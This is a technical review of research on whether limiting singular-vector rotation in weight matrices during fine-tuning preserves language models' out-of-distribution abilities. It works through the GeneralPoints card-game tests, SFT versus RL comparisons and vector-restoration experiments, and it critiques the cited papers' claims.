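# Whether controlling weight-spectrum drift during fine-tuning improves the out-of-distribution robustness of language models

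## Fine-tuning, lost abilities and the singular value decomposition

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further to make it good at something in particular, such as mathematics or legal drafting. This often raises scores on the task in the training data but lowers them on tasks the data does not cover. Since 2025, a research group centred on the Mila institute in Montreal has linked this loss to the rotation of certain directions in the model's weight matrices (the large grids of numbers that training adjusts). If the rotation causes the loss, a training method that keeps those directions fixed should let a model learn the new task without losing its old abilities. It is not yet settled whether such methods work. Most of the dedicated tests use Llama and Qwen models released in 2024 with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and the results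 may not carry over to larger models.

The standard demonstration uses a card game called GeneralPoints, built by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. A model receives four playing cards and must combine their values, using each card once, into an expression that equals 24. During training the jack, queen and king all count as 10. At test time they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hand 1, 3, K, 6 as an example. With the king at 10, one solution is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). With the king at 13, the same expression gives 33, so the model needs a different one, such as (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

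A person who can play by one rule can usually play by the other. Chu and colleagues started from one checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. This checkpoint solved 11.5% of hands under the new rule. From there, more supervised fine-tuning under the old rule lowered this to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation raised it to 15.0%.

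Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each prompt x with a reference answer y and adjusts the weights to make y more probable. It minimises −Σ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the answer and the sum is over the training pairs. The loss is computed for each token (a word or part of one), so a correct answer that differs from the reference still counts as an error. Many hands in the card game have several solutions, and SFT makes the model less likely to give those missing from the training data.

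RL fine-tuning needs no reference answers. The model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the card game, a program checks the numbers and the total, so any valid expression earns the reward. Developers usually run SFT before RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every RL run failed because the model's rambling responses almost never contained an answer the program could score.

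Either kind of training can update every weight in the model. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that trains fewer weights. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. In the usual recipe, which *BaLoRA* (2026) restates, A starts with small random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, the product BA merges into W₀ and adds no computation when the model runs. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. The low rank limits the number of directions the update can use, but they can be any directions.

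### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) tests use the kind of task found in the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use something else, and researchers in this field disagree about what counts as OOD.

Chu and colleagues tested out-of-distribution performance on the same task with one thing altered. Besides the card values, they changed the vocabulary of a navigation task (training on "north" and "east", testing on "left" and "right"), the suits of pictured cards from black to red, and the city from New York to others around the world. Jin and colleagues made a larger change in one of their tests, from computing the rank of a matrix to computing a determinant.

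*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which introduced the protection method RPSFT, uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in a much wider sense. Its models train on mathematics, and six mathematics benchmarks count as in-distribution (ID). The OOD score is an average over six unrelated benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (following explicit instructions), TruthfulQA and a safety benchmark.

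Safety behaviour, such as declining to help with a dangerous request, is a third, separate property, and an average score can hide its decline. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that ordinary SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's out-of-distribution average from 41.6 to 43.3, while the safety score included in that average fell from 59.4 to 57.8.

The tests also differ in where the lost abilities came from. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on mathematics and scored them on general benchmarks, the untouched model had the best OOD average, so the lost abilities had come from earlier training. On the card game, by contrast, "forgetting" is a fall from a peak that fine-tuning produced. In one run that they logged closely, the model broke the required answer format in 80% of its tries at checkpoint 10 and solved no hands under the new rule, but by checkpoint 140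 it solved 17.5%. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper from the same group (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), defines OOD performance as general abilities acquired in pretraining but measures it with the card game, which fits that definition poorly.

Another reason for caution about the card game is that *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the failure to the training prompts, which always stated the same rule. The paper tested models on a version in which the prompt announced a new card rule but the scorer still applied the old one. After ordinary SFT, a Llama model succeeded on 68% of these hands, close to its 71% on the normal game, because it had stopped attending to the sentence about card values. A Qwen model did not show this pattern. Training on prompts with varied card rules raised the Llama model's success rate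 from 0% to 64% when face cards counted as 5, and to 72% when they counted as 7.

Varied prompts did little for the 11, 12, 13 test, where both models stayed at 6 or 7%. That test changes both the rule and the size of the numbers, since values above 10 never occur in training. Training on data with written-out reasoning raised both models to 86%. Lin and colleagues collected that reasoning from a model that had already gone through RL on the game, so the improvement is not entirely due to SFT. Still, a low score on the changed rule can come from how the training data were assembled, so it is weak evidence of damaged arithmetic. Weight changes could still explain the low score, because the data determine which way the weights move.

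### Forgetting without overfitting

When a model overfits, its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on new examples of the same task starts to rise, because the model has fitted the quirks of its training set. Developers watch for that rise and stop training when they see it.

A developer with only ID data would miss OOD forgetting. In the card-game runs of Jin and colleagues, ID test loss kept falling and ID accuracy kept rising long after accuracy under the changed rule had peaked. In the earlier paper by Jin and colleagues, which calls some of the same behaviour overfitting, the Llama model's OOD accuracy fell from 17.5% at its peak to 9.0% at the end of SFT. The term "OOD forgetting" is broader than "catastrophic forgetting", which means doing worse than the original model on something it could do before. OOD forgetting covers any fall in OOD scores during fine-tuning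 while ID scores hold or rise.

Loss on OOD examples is also an unreliable sign of forgetting. Jin and colleagues found that it began to rise around checkpoint 50, while OOD accuracy kept improving until about checkpoint 140. They attribute this to the model misreading face cards more often, which raised token-level loss, while its arithmetic improved on the hands it read correctly. Accuracy is therefore a safer guide to when forgetting starts, though it takes longer to measure.

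### A weight matrix as directions and stretches

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into simple channels by factoring W as UΣVᵀ. The columns vᵢ of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns uᵢ of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σᵢ, which are non-negative stretch factors in descending order. Channel i multiplies the component of the input along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The output of W is the sum of the channel outputs. A matrix in the Llama models can have up to 4,096 channels.

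For the 2 × 2 matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), the product WᵀW has rows (52, 36) and (36, 73). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 125λ + 2500 = 0, which gives 100 and 25, and the singular values are their square roots, 10 and 5. The matching eigenvectors are the input directions, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). W maps v₁ to (10, 0) and v₂ to (0, 5), so the output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

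Two edits to this matrix illustrate the important difference. The first multiplies the top row by 1.1. The second keeps the singular values and output directions but turns the input directions by about 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

| Matrix | Rows | Singular values | Leading input direction | Output for the input (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (6, 8), (−4, 3) | 10, 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (10, 0) |
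| Stretched | (6.6, 8.8), (−4, 3) | 11, 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (11, 0) |
| Rotated | (8, 6), (−3, 4) | 10, 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | (9.6, 1.4) |

The stretch makes the old signal come out stronger along the same line, while the rotation sends part of it to an output that used to receive none. The rotation leaves the singular values unchanged, but later layers, which were trained on the old output, now receive a different mixture.

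### Measuring rotation

Comparing each singular vector with its counterpart after fine-tuning can give a misleading measure of rotation when two singular values are close. Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries 5.01 and 5.00, and training changes them to 5.00 and 5.01. Each entry has changed by only 0.01, so the matrix behaves almost as it did before. But the SVD sorts by size, so the leading input direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an apparent rotation of 90 degrees. Such near-ties are common among thousands of singular values.

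Jin and colleagues therefore compare whole subspaces. They make the k leading input directions before fine-tuning the columns of a matrix Vₖ, and those after fine-tuning the columns of V′ₖ. The k × k matrix VₖᵀV′ₖ contains all the dot products between the two sets. Its singular values lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The subspaces share a direction if one of these angles is 0, and one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other if an angle is 90 degrees. The same procedure works for output directions.

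For the rotated matrix in the table with k = 1, the dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the principal angle is 16.3 degrees. With k = 2 both angles are zero, since any two perpendicular directions span the whole plane. The false alarm from the near-tie also disappears at k = 2, but it remains at k = 1 because the cut falls between the two nearly equal values. A principal angle is hard to interpret without knowing k, and a sudden jump at one k may reflect only where the cut fell.

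### The hypothesis

In this context, mathematicians use "spectrum" to mean only the singular values, but the claim about fine-tuning is mainly about the singular vectors. Jin and colleagues found that the singular values hardly change during fine-tuning, and that restoring the original values barely affects performance. The name "weight-spectrum drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because the change is mostly a rotation of the singular vectors.

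The hypothesis is that limiting how much a weight matrix's dominant directions rotate during fine-tuning preserves abilities that the training data does not exercise. The dominant directions are those with the k largest singular values. RPSFT penalizes changes to how the matrix acts between these directions, with k = 768 by default. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* argues that they carry general-purpose transformations shared by many tasks, and that the model can learn a new task by changing the rest of the matrix.

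Jin and colleagues have become more careful about causation. In their earlier paper, their main hypothesis was that a shift of key singular directions is the primary cause of the OOD drop. In the later one, they report a correlation, suggest that controlling rotation "may improve OOD robustness", and list other possible factors, including the data mixture and optimisation noise. This caution is warranted because weights tend to move further from their starting point the longer SFT runs, so rotation and forgetting could increase together even if neither caused the other.

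## What measurements of fine-tuned weights show

Jin and colleagues tested many checkpoints saved during fine-tuning to see when forgetting begins. They trained every weight of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks (the card game, street navigation and matrix rank), with 234 test items per task. They studied the card game most closely, starting separate RL runs from many SFT checkpoints of both models. Each RL run took a day on four H100 processors, so they could not do this for every task.

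### OOD accuracy during SFT

The Llama model solved 41 of the 234 hands (17.5%) at checkpoint 140 and 21 (9.0%) at the end of SFT (checkpoint 1,100). At an accuracy of about 17%, a sample of this size has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the fall of 8.5 points is probably real. The Qwen model went from 46 solved hands to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The position and height of the peak are less certain than the fall. Between checkpoints 60 and 150, the Llama model's score ranged from 13.2% to 17.5% and averaged 15.6%. The highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance, so 17.5% probably overstates the model's performance at checkpoint 140. The test is also described inconsistently in an appendix, which lists 24 problems with up to six attempts at each but gives a score for checkpoint 20, 1.28%, that is impossible with 24 problems and matches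 3 out of 234.

There is clearer evidence of forgetting in a second ordinary SFT run on the card game, which Jin and colleagues used as a baseline for their protection method. Between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7% (from 38 hands to 11), while ID accuracy rose from 24.8% to 76.1%.

In two of the Qwen runs on the other two tasks, OOD accuracy peaked late in SFT instead of peaking early and then declining for a long time. In one run, it peaked at checkpoint 95 and RL began at checkpoint 100. In the other, it peaked at 650 and RL began at 800. Stopping SFT early in those runs would have missed the peak.

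Scores on general benchmarks fell too. Between its best OOD checkpoint and the end of SFT, the Llama model dropped from 81 to 62 on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and from 46 to 36 on MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many academic subjects). The Qwen model lost 6 and 7 points on the same two tests but gained 4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

### What RL restores

RL raised the Llama model's OOD accuracy from 9.0% back to 15.4% but lowered its ID accuracy somewhat. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL recovers lost ability but rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint. That comparison slightly favors SFT, because they picked the SFT checkpoint for its high score on the same test. The 15.4% is close to the 15.6% average for checkpoints 60 to 150, so RL seems to have returned OOD accuracy to roughly its level before the decline.

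RL improved the Llama model's OOD accuracy only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where ID accuracy was roughly 40% to 80%. Jin and colleagues used PPO, an RL algorithm that makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. Their explanation is that when nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed, there is little difference in reward to learn from and the updates become erratic.

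A second set of runs does not fit the 40–80% range. These runs used the Qwen model and GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

| SFT checkpoint where RL began | ID accuracy before RL (%) | OOD accuracy before RL (%) | OOD accuracy after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
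| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 | 14.1 | 7.7 |

RL helped at checkpoint 500, where ID accuracy was below 40%, but did serious harm at checkpoints 1,300 and 1,500, where ID accuracy was about 61%. The table does support the broader claim that RL helps most from the middle of SFT. OOD accuracy does not fall steadily, since the Qwen model's was higher at checkpoint 1,300 than at any of the six checkpoints from 700 to 1,200.

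RL can also cause forgetting by itself. When Jin and colleagues ran 400 steps of GRPO on the original Qwen model without SFT first, its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fell from 33.9 to 15.2. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form as well as getting questions wrong.

### Forgetting on public benchmarks

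In a test closer to ordinary practice, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public collection of worked reasoning, and then ran RL on mathematics problems. The average over six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.26 to 51.11 after SFT, then rose to 54.64 after RL. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average was 46.36 before SFT, 41.98 after SFT and 43.57 after RL.

The scores that the paper labels "OOD-max" are the models' scores before any fine-tuning, although the label suggests an early peak like the one in the card game. For the 3-billion-parameter model, another table lists the same scores for checkpoint 0, and the 7-billion-parameter model's starting scores match the base model's scores elsewhere in the paper. These runs therefore show ordinary catastrophic forgetting followed by partial recovery, and they give no evidence that OOD ability first rises and then falls.

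The averages also make the recovery look more complete than it was. SFT cut the larger model's IFEval score from 61.4 to 52.1, and RL raised it only to 52.3. SFT lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 67.1 to 65.7, but RL raised it to 71.4, higher than before fine-tuning. RL made up for much of the lost average by improving the model in other areas, and it barely restored instruction following, the ability SFT had damaged most.

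The smaller model got steadily worse at following instructions during SFT. Its IFEval score fell from 54.2 at the start to 47.3 at checkpoint 600 and 39.4 at checkpoint 2,400. RL from checkpoint 600 raised the score by about one point, and RL from checkpoint 2,400 lowered it by about one.

Losses of this size are not unusual. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies with losses of about 2% to about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The 2% loss came from running SFT and preference training in sequence, and the 10% loss came from fine-tuning on a series of tasks, where bigger models forgot more. Another listed study attributes most of the decline it found to lost instruction following, which matches the Qwen results. Some of these losses may be recoverable, since a third study concludes that fine-tuning changes how the model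 identifies the task but does not erase the underlying ability.

### Singular values and angles

Jin and colleagues then found that the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in one Llama attention layer (the matrices that determine how the model draws on earlier tokens) changed by at most about 0.005. The SFT comparison runs from checkpoint 140 to the end, when the model was forgetting. The changes looked like noise around zero and did not cluster among the largest or smallest values. A change of 0.005 is negligible for a singular value of 10 but large for one of 0.01, so the result is more convincing for the largest singular values than for the smallest.

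The angle measurements are harder to interpret. One figure compares a first-layer matrix before and after fine-tuning, using all its singular vectors. The smallest principal angle is 25 to 30 degrees, and the rest rise towards 90. The curves for the end of SFT and the end of RL coincide. In the later paper, the matrix is described as the one that computes attention keys, but in the earlier paper, Jin and colleagues report the same angles and overlap for a different matrix, the up-projection in that layer's feed-forward block.

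A separate table lists far smaller angles. After ordinary SFT, the leading input directions had rotated by 0.0 degrees up to rank 8 and by 0.84 degrees at rank 256. The angle rises sharply to 13.9 degrees at rank 512, perhaps because the rank-512 cutoff falls between two nearly equal singular values.

The figure and the table cannot both be right about the same set of directions in the same matrix. If the 256 leading directions before and after training differ by less than 1 degree, the full set, which includes those 256, must also contain a match within 1 degree, so its smallest principal angle cannot be 25 degrees. The two results might come from different matrices, different models, or the input side of one matrix and the output side of another. Jin and colleagues do not say which matrix the table describes, so readers cannot reconcile the two results from the paper.

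There is also a reason to doubt the larger angles. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have a smallest principal angle close to arccos(2√(a(1 − a))), where a = k/n, if k and n are large and k is at most half of n. The Llama model's key matrix has 4,096 input dimensions and 1,024 output dimensions, so its input directions span a quarter of the input space, and the formula gives 30 degrees. The up-projection has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, so its output directions span two-sevenths of the output space, and the formula gives 25.4 degrees. In both cases, the remaining angles range up to 90 degrees.

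If the figure comes from the Llama model, its angles are about what two unrelated matrices would give. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of one millionth is unlikely to have changed a layer that much in a model that still worked. A mistake in the comparison seems more likely, and it would also explain why SFT and RL produced the same curve. The figure is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning causes large rotations.

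The table raises a different problem for the claim that RL heals by undoing rotation. The leading direction has turned by 0.27 degrees in the RL column and 0.0 in the SFT column, and at rank 16 the angles are 0.77 and 0.09 degrees. According to the caption, every column is measured from the base model, but the RL column's heading, "SFT-to-RL", suggests that its angles are measured from the SFT model. RL either moved the leading directions further from the base model, if the caption is right, or turned them more than SFT had, if the heading is right. In both cases, RL did not turn them back. At rank 512 the RL angle is only 1.03 degrees, which could mean that RL reversed most of the rotation there, but only if the caption is right.

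The angles are small enough that rounding could account for many of the differences in the table. An error of 0.0001 in a cosine close to 1 appears as an angle of 0.8 degrees.

### Which part of the spectrum moves

Other groups have made similar measurements and reached conflicting conclusions about how much the leading singular vectors change. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they are the most stable part of a fine-tuned matrix. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that they change the most. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer depends on whether the training is SFT or RL.

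| Study | Models | Singular values | Leading singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B | Changes of at most about 0.005 | Under 1 degree up to rank 256 in the table; at least 25 degrees in the figure |
| Yu and colleagues | BERT-type language models, vision models and models of brain signals | Small changes in most models | Stable, with more change at lower ranks |
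| Si and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Largest values grow, others hardly change | Nearly perpendicular to the old ones, with the rest stable |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Clear change under SFT, very little under RL | Much more rotation under SFT than under RL |

Wedin's theorem, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues use, helps explain some of the disagreement. Let ΔW be the change in a weight matrix and ‖ΔW‖ the largest singular value of that change. For small changes, the sine of the largest angle between the old and new top-k subspaces is at most about ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁), where the denominator is the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it.

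A small update should leave the leading singular directions of a trained matrix almost unchanged and mix up the middle ones, because the largest singular values tend to be far apart and the middle ones close together. For example, if a matrix has singular values 10 and 5, an update of size 0.5 can turn the leading direction by at most about 6 degrees. If the singular values were 5.01 and 5.00, the same update could turn it by any amount.

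Yu and colleagues compared published models before and after fine-tuning, including 18 language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the smaller the update was relative to the original weights, the better the leading vectors kept their direction. Some kept their direction even under a large update because the update pointed the same way. The language models were BERT-type systems and others of similar age, which mostly classify text rather than generate it, so the result may not hold for current models trained to write long answers.

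How fast the singular vectors turn also depends on the task. When Yu and colleagues trained a small image model from the same starting point with correct labels and with shuffled ones, the vectors turned much faster with the shuffled labels. Singular values can also change substantially. In two vision models previously trained on paired images and text, fine-tuning changed the singular values of the last block by 33% to 102% of their original overall size, compared with less than about 3% in most of the other models Yu and colleagues measured.

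The result from Si and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the theorem. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B on 170,000 commonsense questions, then compared each old singular vector with the new one in the same position. The top pairs were nearly perpendicular, while the lower ones matched closely. Small random updates would instead leave the top pairs closely matched and rotate the lower ones. One possible explanation is that training mixed or reordered the top few directions among themselves, as can happen when their singular values are nearly equal, while the subspace they span barely moved. Principal angles between the old and new subspaces would show whether this happened, but Si and colleagues compared only individual vectors.

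Zhu and colleagues used principal angles to measure how far the weights' leading subspaces rotated during fine-tuning. In one comparison, they chose two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores, one trained with SFT and the other with RL. The SFT model's subspaces had rotated substantially more, and its singular values had changed more. RL also produced little rotation in models trained to search the web or fix software, and in Llama models tuned on human preferences.

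One proposed explanation for the difference is that RL makes smaller updates. RL trains on the model's own answers and limits how far the model's behaviour can move in one step, so each change to the weights is small, and by Wedin's theorem the rotation of the singular subspaces is small too. Consistent with this, SFT on Qwen3-8B left only 0.6% of the stored weights unchanged, whereas RL from that SFT model left 69.5% unchanged. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because the storage format drops very small changes, but it still suggests that RL moved the weights much less.

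Zhu and colleagues argue that RL also changes different weights. They rebuilt each matrix using only its top singular directions and marked the largest entries in the result as "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict. They also used RL to train only some of the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training just the principal weights worked worst, while freezing the large principal weights and training the remaining 70% or so gave nearly the same result as full RL. RL can apparently improve a model's performance in mathematics without changing the weights most closely tied to the top singular directions.

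These findings conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who found no difference between SFT and RL in one comparison and more rotation of the leading directions under RL in another. Zhu and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they measured more models, named them, and checked every layer of the matrices they compared. Their SFT models had also been trained far more extensively than models trained on a card game. This additional training may have produced larger rotations than the small ones in Jin and colleagues' table.

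### Rotation as a cause of forgetting

Even accurately measured angles would not show that rotation causes OOD loss, since both could grow with the length of training. A fair comparison would need models whose weights moved the same distance but rotated by different amounts. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes the earlier finding only as an association.

Jin and colleagues report angles only for the end points of training and do not track rotation and OOD accuracy across checkpoints, so the published angles do not establish a close correlation between the two. If their overlapping curves are correct, the model that had forgotten and the model that had recovered were rotated equally far from the original, so the amount of rotation cannot explain the difference between them. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments that put old singular vectors back into a fine-tuned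 model.

Across many models, Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how well singular vectors kept their direction and how well the model performed. This is only weak evidence against the rotation hypothesis, because they measured accuracy only on the fine-tuning task and the models' training differed widely. Some models had hardly changed, which keeps the vectors in place regardless of how well the model performs.

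Rotation can also leave a model's behaviour exactly the same. Suppose one matrix W₁ feeds directly into another, W₂, so the pair computes W₂W₁x. For any rotation R, replacing them with RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ gives the same output, because RᵀR is the identity. The output directions of the first matrix could therefore turn by 80 degrees without affecting the model's output. The cancellation is exact for the value and output matrices within an attention head, but it generally fails in feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear step separates the matrices.

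Jin and colleagues made this argument in their earlier paper to explain why fine-tuning rotates singular vectors but leaves singular values unchanged. They claimed that rotating the vectors is easier for the optimiser than changing the values. The proof mistakenly treats the square of a small change in the singular values as the same size as the change itself. With that corrected, rotating the vectors and changing the values are about equally easy, so the argument no longer explains why training would favour rotation. The cancellation still holds, so an angle alone cannot measure how much damage fine-tuning has done.

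Forgetting and rotation might also share a cause in the training data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL across several models and tasks, and examined whether the source of the training answers could explain the difference. SFT reference answers usually come from outside the model. Training on such unfamiliar answers could move the weights further and cause more rotation, even if some other part of the weight change caused the forgetting.

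*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a classifier in which the style of the training answers causes forgetting. Every training answer is correct, but the answers favour one way of expressing each class over equally good alternatives. Learning that preference shifts the boundary between classes, which causes errors on inputs the model used to classify correctly. Under idealised conditions, RL avoids the problem because it rewards all correct answers equally. The model is far simpler than a language model, but it shows how SFT could cause forgetting through the content of its training answers. If something similar happens in language models, rotation could be a symptom of forgetting rather than its cause, and preventing rotation might not preserve the model's earlier abilities.

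## Experiments that put the old singular vectors back

To test whether the rotation of singular vectors matters, Jin and colleagues took models that had already lost OOD accuracy, put back singular vectors from before the loss, and checked whether the accuracy returned. Both of their papers rely on this experiment, but the setups differ.

### How the experiment works

In their later paper, Jin and colleagues start with two checkpoints from SFT on the card game. The early one has the best OOD accuracy (checkpoint 140 for Llama, 120 for Qwen), and the late one is the end of SFT (1,100 and 800). For each weight matrix they edit, they follow three steps:

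1. They decompose the early matrix into U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ and the late matrix into U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ.
2. They build two hybrids. U₂Σ₁V₂ᵀ combines the old singular values with the new vectors, and U₁Σ₂V₁ᵀ combines the old vectors with the new singular values.
3. They put one kind of hybrid into the late model and test it on the card game under both rules.

If restoring the old singular vectors recovers OOD accuracy and restoring the old singular values does not, rotation is more likely to be the cause of the loss. The edits cover matrices in the attention layers and the feed-forward blocks.

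Jin and colleagues also restored the singular vectors in stages to find out which vectors and layers account for the loss. They restored the top 64 vectors in every layer, then the top 256, and so on up to all 4,096 in Llama. Separately, they restored the first 5 layers, then the first 10, and so on through the whole model. They repeated the procedure for RL, with the end of SFT as the old checkpoint and the end of RL as the new one.

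### What the restorations did

Restoring the singular values barely changed ID or OOD accuracy in either model, whether after SFT or after RL. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for other models. That study replaced the singular values of post-trained models with those of the base model, scaled by one constant per matrix type. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks and two tests of academic knowledge stayed nearly the same, and some reasoning models improved slightly.

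Restoring the vectors had a much larger effect, mostly in Llama. The table gives the results for SFT.

| Model | Restorations that lowered ID accuracy | Restorations that recovered OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Top 2,560 vectors; first 30 layers | Top 768 and last 1,024 vectors; first 10 and last 5 layers |
| Qwen | Top 2,048 vectors; first 15 layers | Little response |

Qwen had little to recover, since it had lost only 6 of the 46 hands it could solve at its peak. The later paper is inconsistent about how much the restoration helped Qwen. It describes Qwen's OOD accuracy as "relatively robust" to the restoration, but justifies its protection method by saying that restoring the top vectors significantly recovered OOD performance in both models.

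In the earlier paper, Jin and colleagues took the old vectors from the original pretrained model instead of an early SFT checkpoint. They report that a model regains 70 to 80% of its OOD performance when they restore either the leading fifth of its singular directions or the first quarter of its layers. They do not specify whether this is a share of the peak accuracy or of the accuracy lost. For Qwen it must be the accuracy lost, because the model still had 87% of its peak accuracy before any restoration. That recovery amounts to solving four or five more hands out of 234. For Llama, the final accuracy could be about 12 to 14% if the figure is a share of the peak, or about 15 to 16% if it is a share of the accuracy lost.

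The two papers report roughly similar results across layers. In the earlier one, restoring the old singular vectors in the middle layers lowered ID accuracy the most, while restoring those in the outer layers raised OOD accuracy the most. But the earlier paper concludes that knowledge of the trained task is spread across the whole spectrum, and the later one places it mainly in the leading vectors.

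In the earlier paper, Jin and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, putting the SFT model's singular vectors into the RL-trained model. OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6% in Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% in Qwen. They write that this shows "unequivocally" that the directions found by RL are essential to its success. If they used the usual 234 hands, Llama got about 13 fewer hands right, a drop of 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and Qwen got about two fewer. These drops are too small to support such a strong claim.

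Yu and colleagues did a similar experiment on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They put pretrained singular vectors back into fine-tuned versions of the model and kept the new singular values. This harmed performance on the fine-tuning tasks much less than in the experiment above. The drop was slight, especially when they replaced only the leading vectors. Swapping vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks also did little harm. They edited the attention and feed-forward matrices in separate tests, so much of the model kept its fine-tuned weights. They tested only the fine-tuning tasks, so the results do not show whether the old vectors restored any lost ability.

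### A hybrid with the old vectors is almost the old matrix

There is a problem with reading the recovery as evidence about rotation. Neither paper by Jin and colleagues raises it, but it follows from the algebra of the hybrids. The difference between the hybrid with the old vectors and the early matrix is

U₁Σ₂V₁ᵀ − U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ = U₁(Σ₂ − Σ₁)V₁ᵀ.

The right-hand side contains only the change in the singular values. If they hardly changed, the hybrid with the old vectors is almost the early matrix and, by the same algebra, the hybrid with the old values is almost the late matrix.

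As an example of both effects, suppose the early matrix is the 2 × 2 matrix from the introduction to the SVD, and training turns its input directions by 16 degrees and raises its larger singular value from 10 to 10.1.

| Matrix | Singular values | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10, 5 | (6, 8), (−4, 3) |
| Late | 10.1, 5 | (8.08, 6.06), (−3, 4) |
| Hybrid with old values | 10, 5 | (8, 6), (−3, 4) |
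| Hybrid with old vectors | 10.1, 5 | (6.06, 8.08), (−4, 3) |

In the Llama layer that Jin and colleagues measured, no singular value changed by more than about 0.005. A hybrid matrix with the early singular vectors and late singular values therefore produces nearly the same output as the early matrix, differing by at most about 0.005 for any input vector of length 1. Restoring every singular vector in every edited matrix comes close to loading the early checkpoint, except that unedited parts, such as the embeddings, keep their late values.

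The early checkpoint had better OOD accuracy and worse ID accuracy than the late one, so a model with weights close to the early checkpoint's should too. Restoring the old singular vectors in Llama produced this result, but it would have done so whatever caused the forgetting, because undoing nearly all of the weight change also undoes the harmful part. The null result from restoring the singular values is equally uninformative, because that edit barely changed the late model.

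The reverse test has the same weakness. Putting the SFT model's vectors into the RL model nearly recreates the SFT model, which scored 9.0% in Llama and 17.1% in Qwen. The hybrids scored slightly higher, at 10.6% and 19.0%.

Two of the reported results do not fit this account. One is that in Llama's RL stage, restoring the singular vectors from the end of SFT lowered ID accuracy. RL had also lowered ID accuracy, so undoing its changes to the vectors should have raised the score. Accuracy fell even after a full restoration, so the drop cannot be explained by a mismatch between restored and unrestored parts, which might be how partial restorations damage a model.

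The other is the earlier paper's use of pretrained vectors. Restoring all of them should nearly recreate the pretrained model, which had not yet learned the card game's answer format. Even at checkpoint 10 of SFT, the model solved no hands under the changed rule. Yet Jin and colleagues report that Llama's OOD accuracy generally improved as they restored more vectors. They may have edited only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward blocks could have preserved the format. Alternatively, the old vectors may have come from an early SFT checkpoint, as in the later paper. The earlier paper still contains an author's notes about missing explanations, so an error in its description is plausible.

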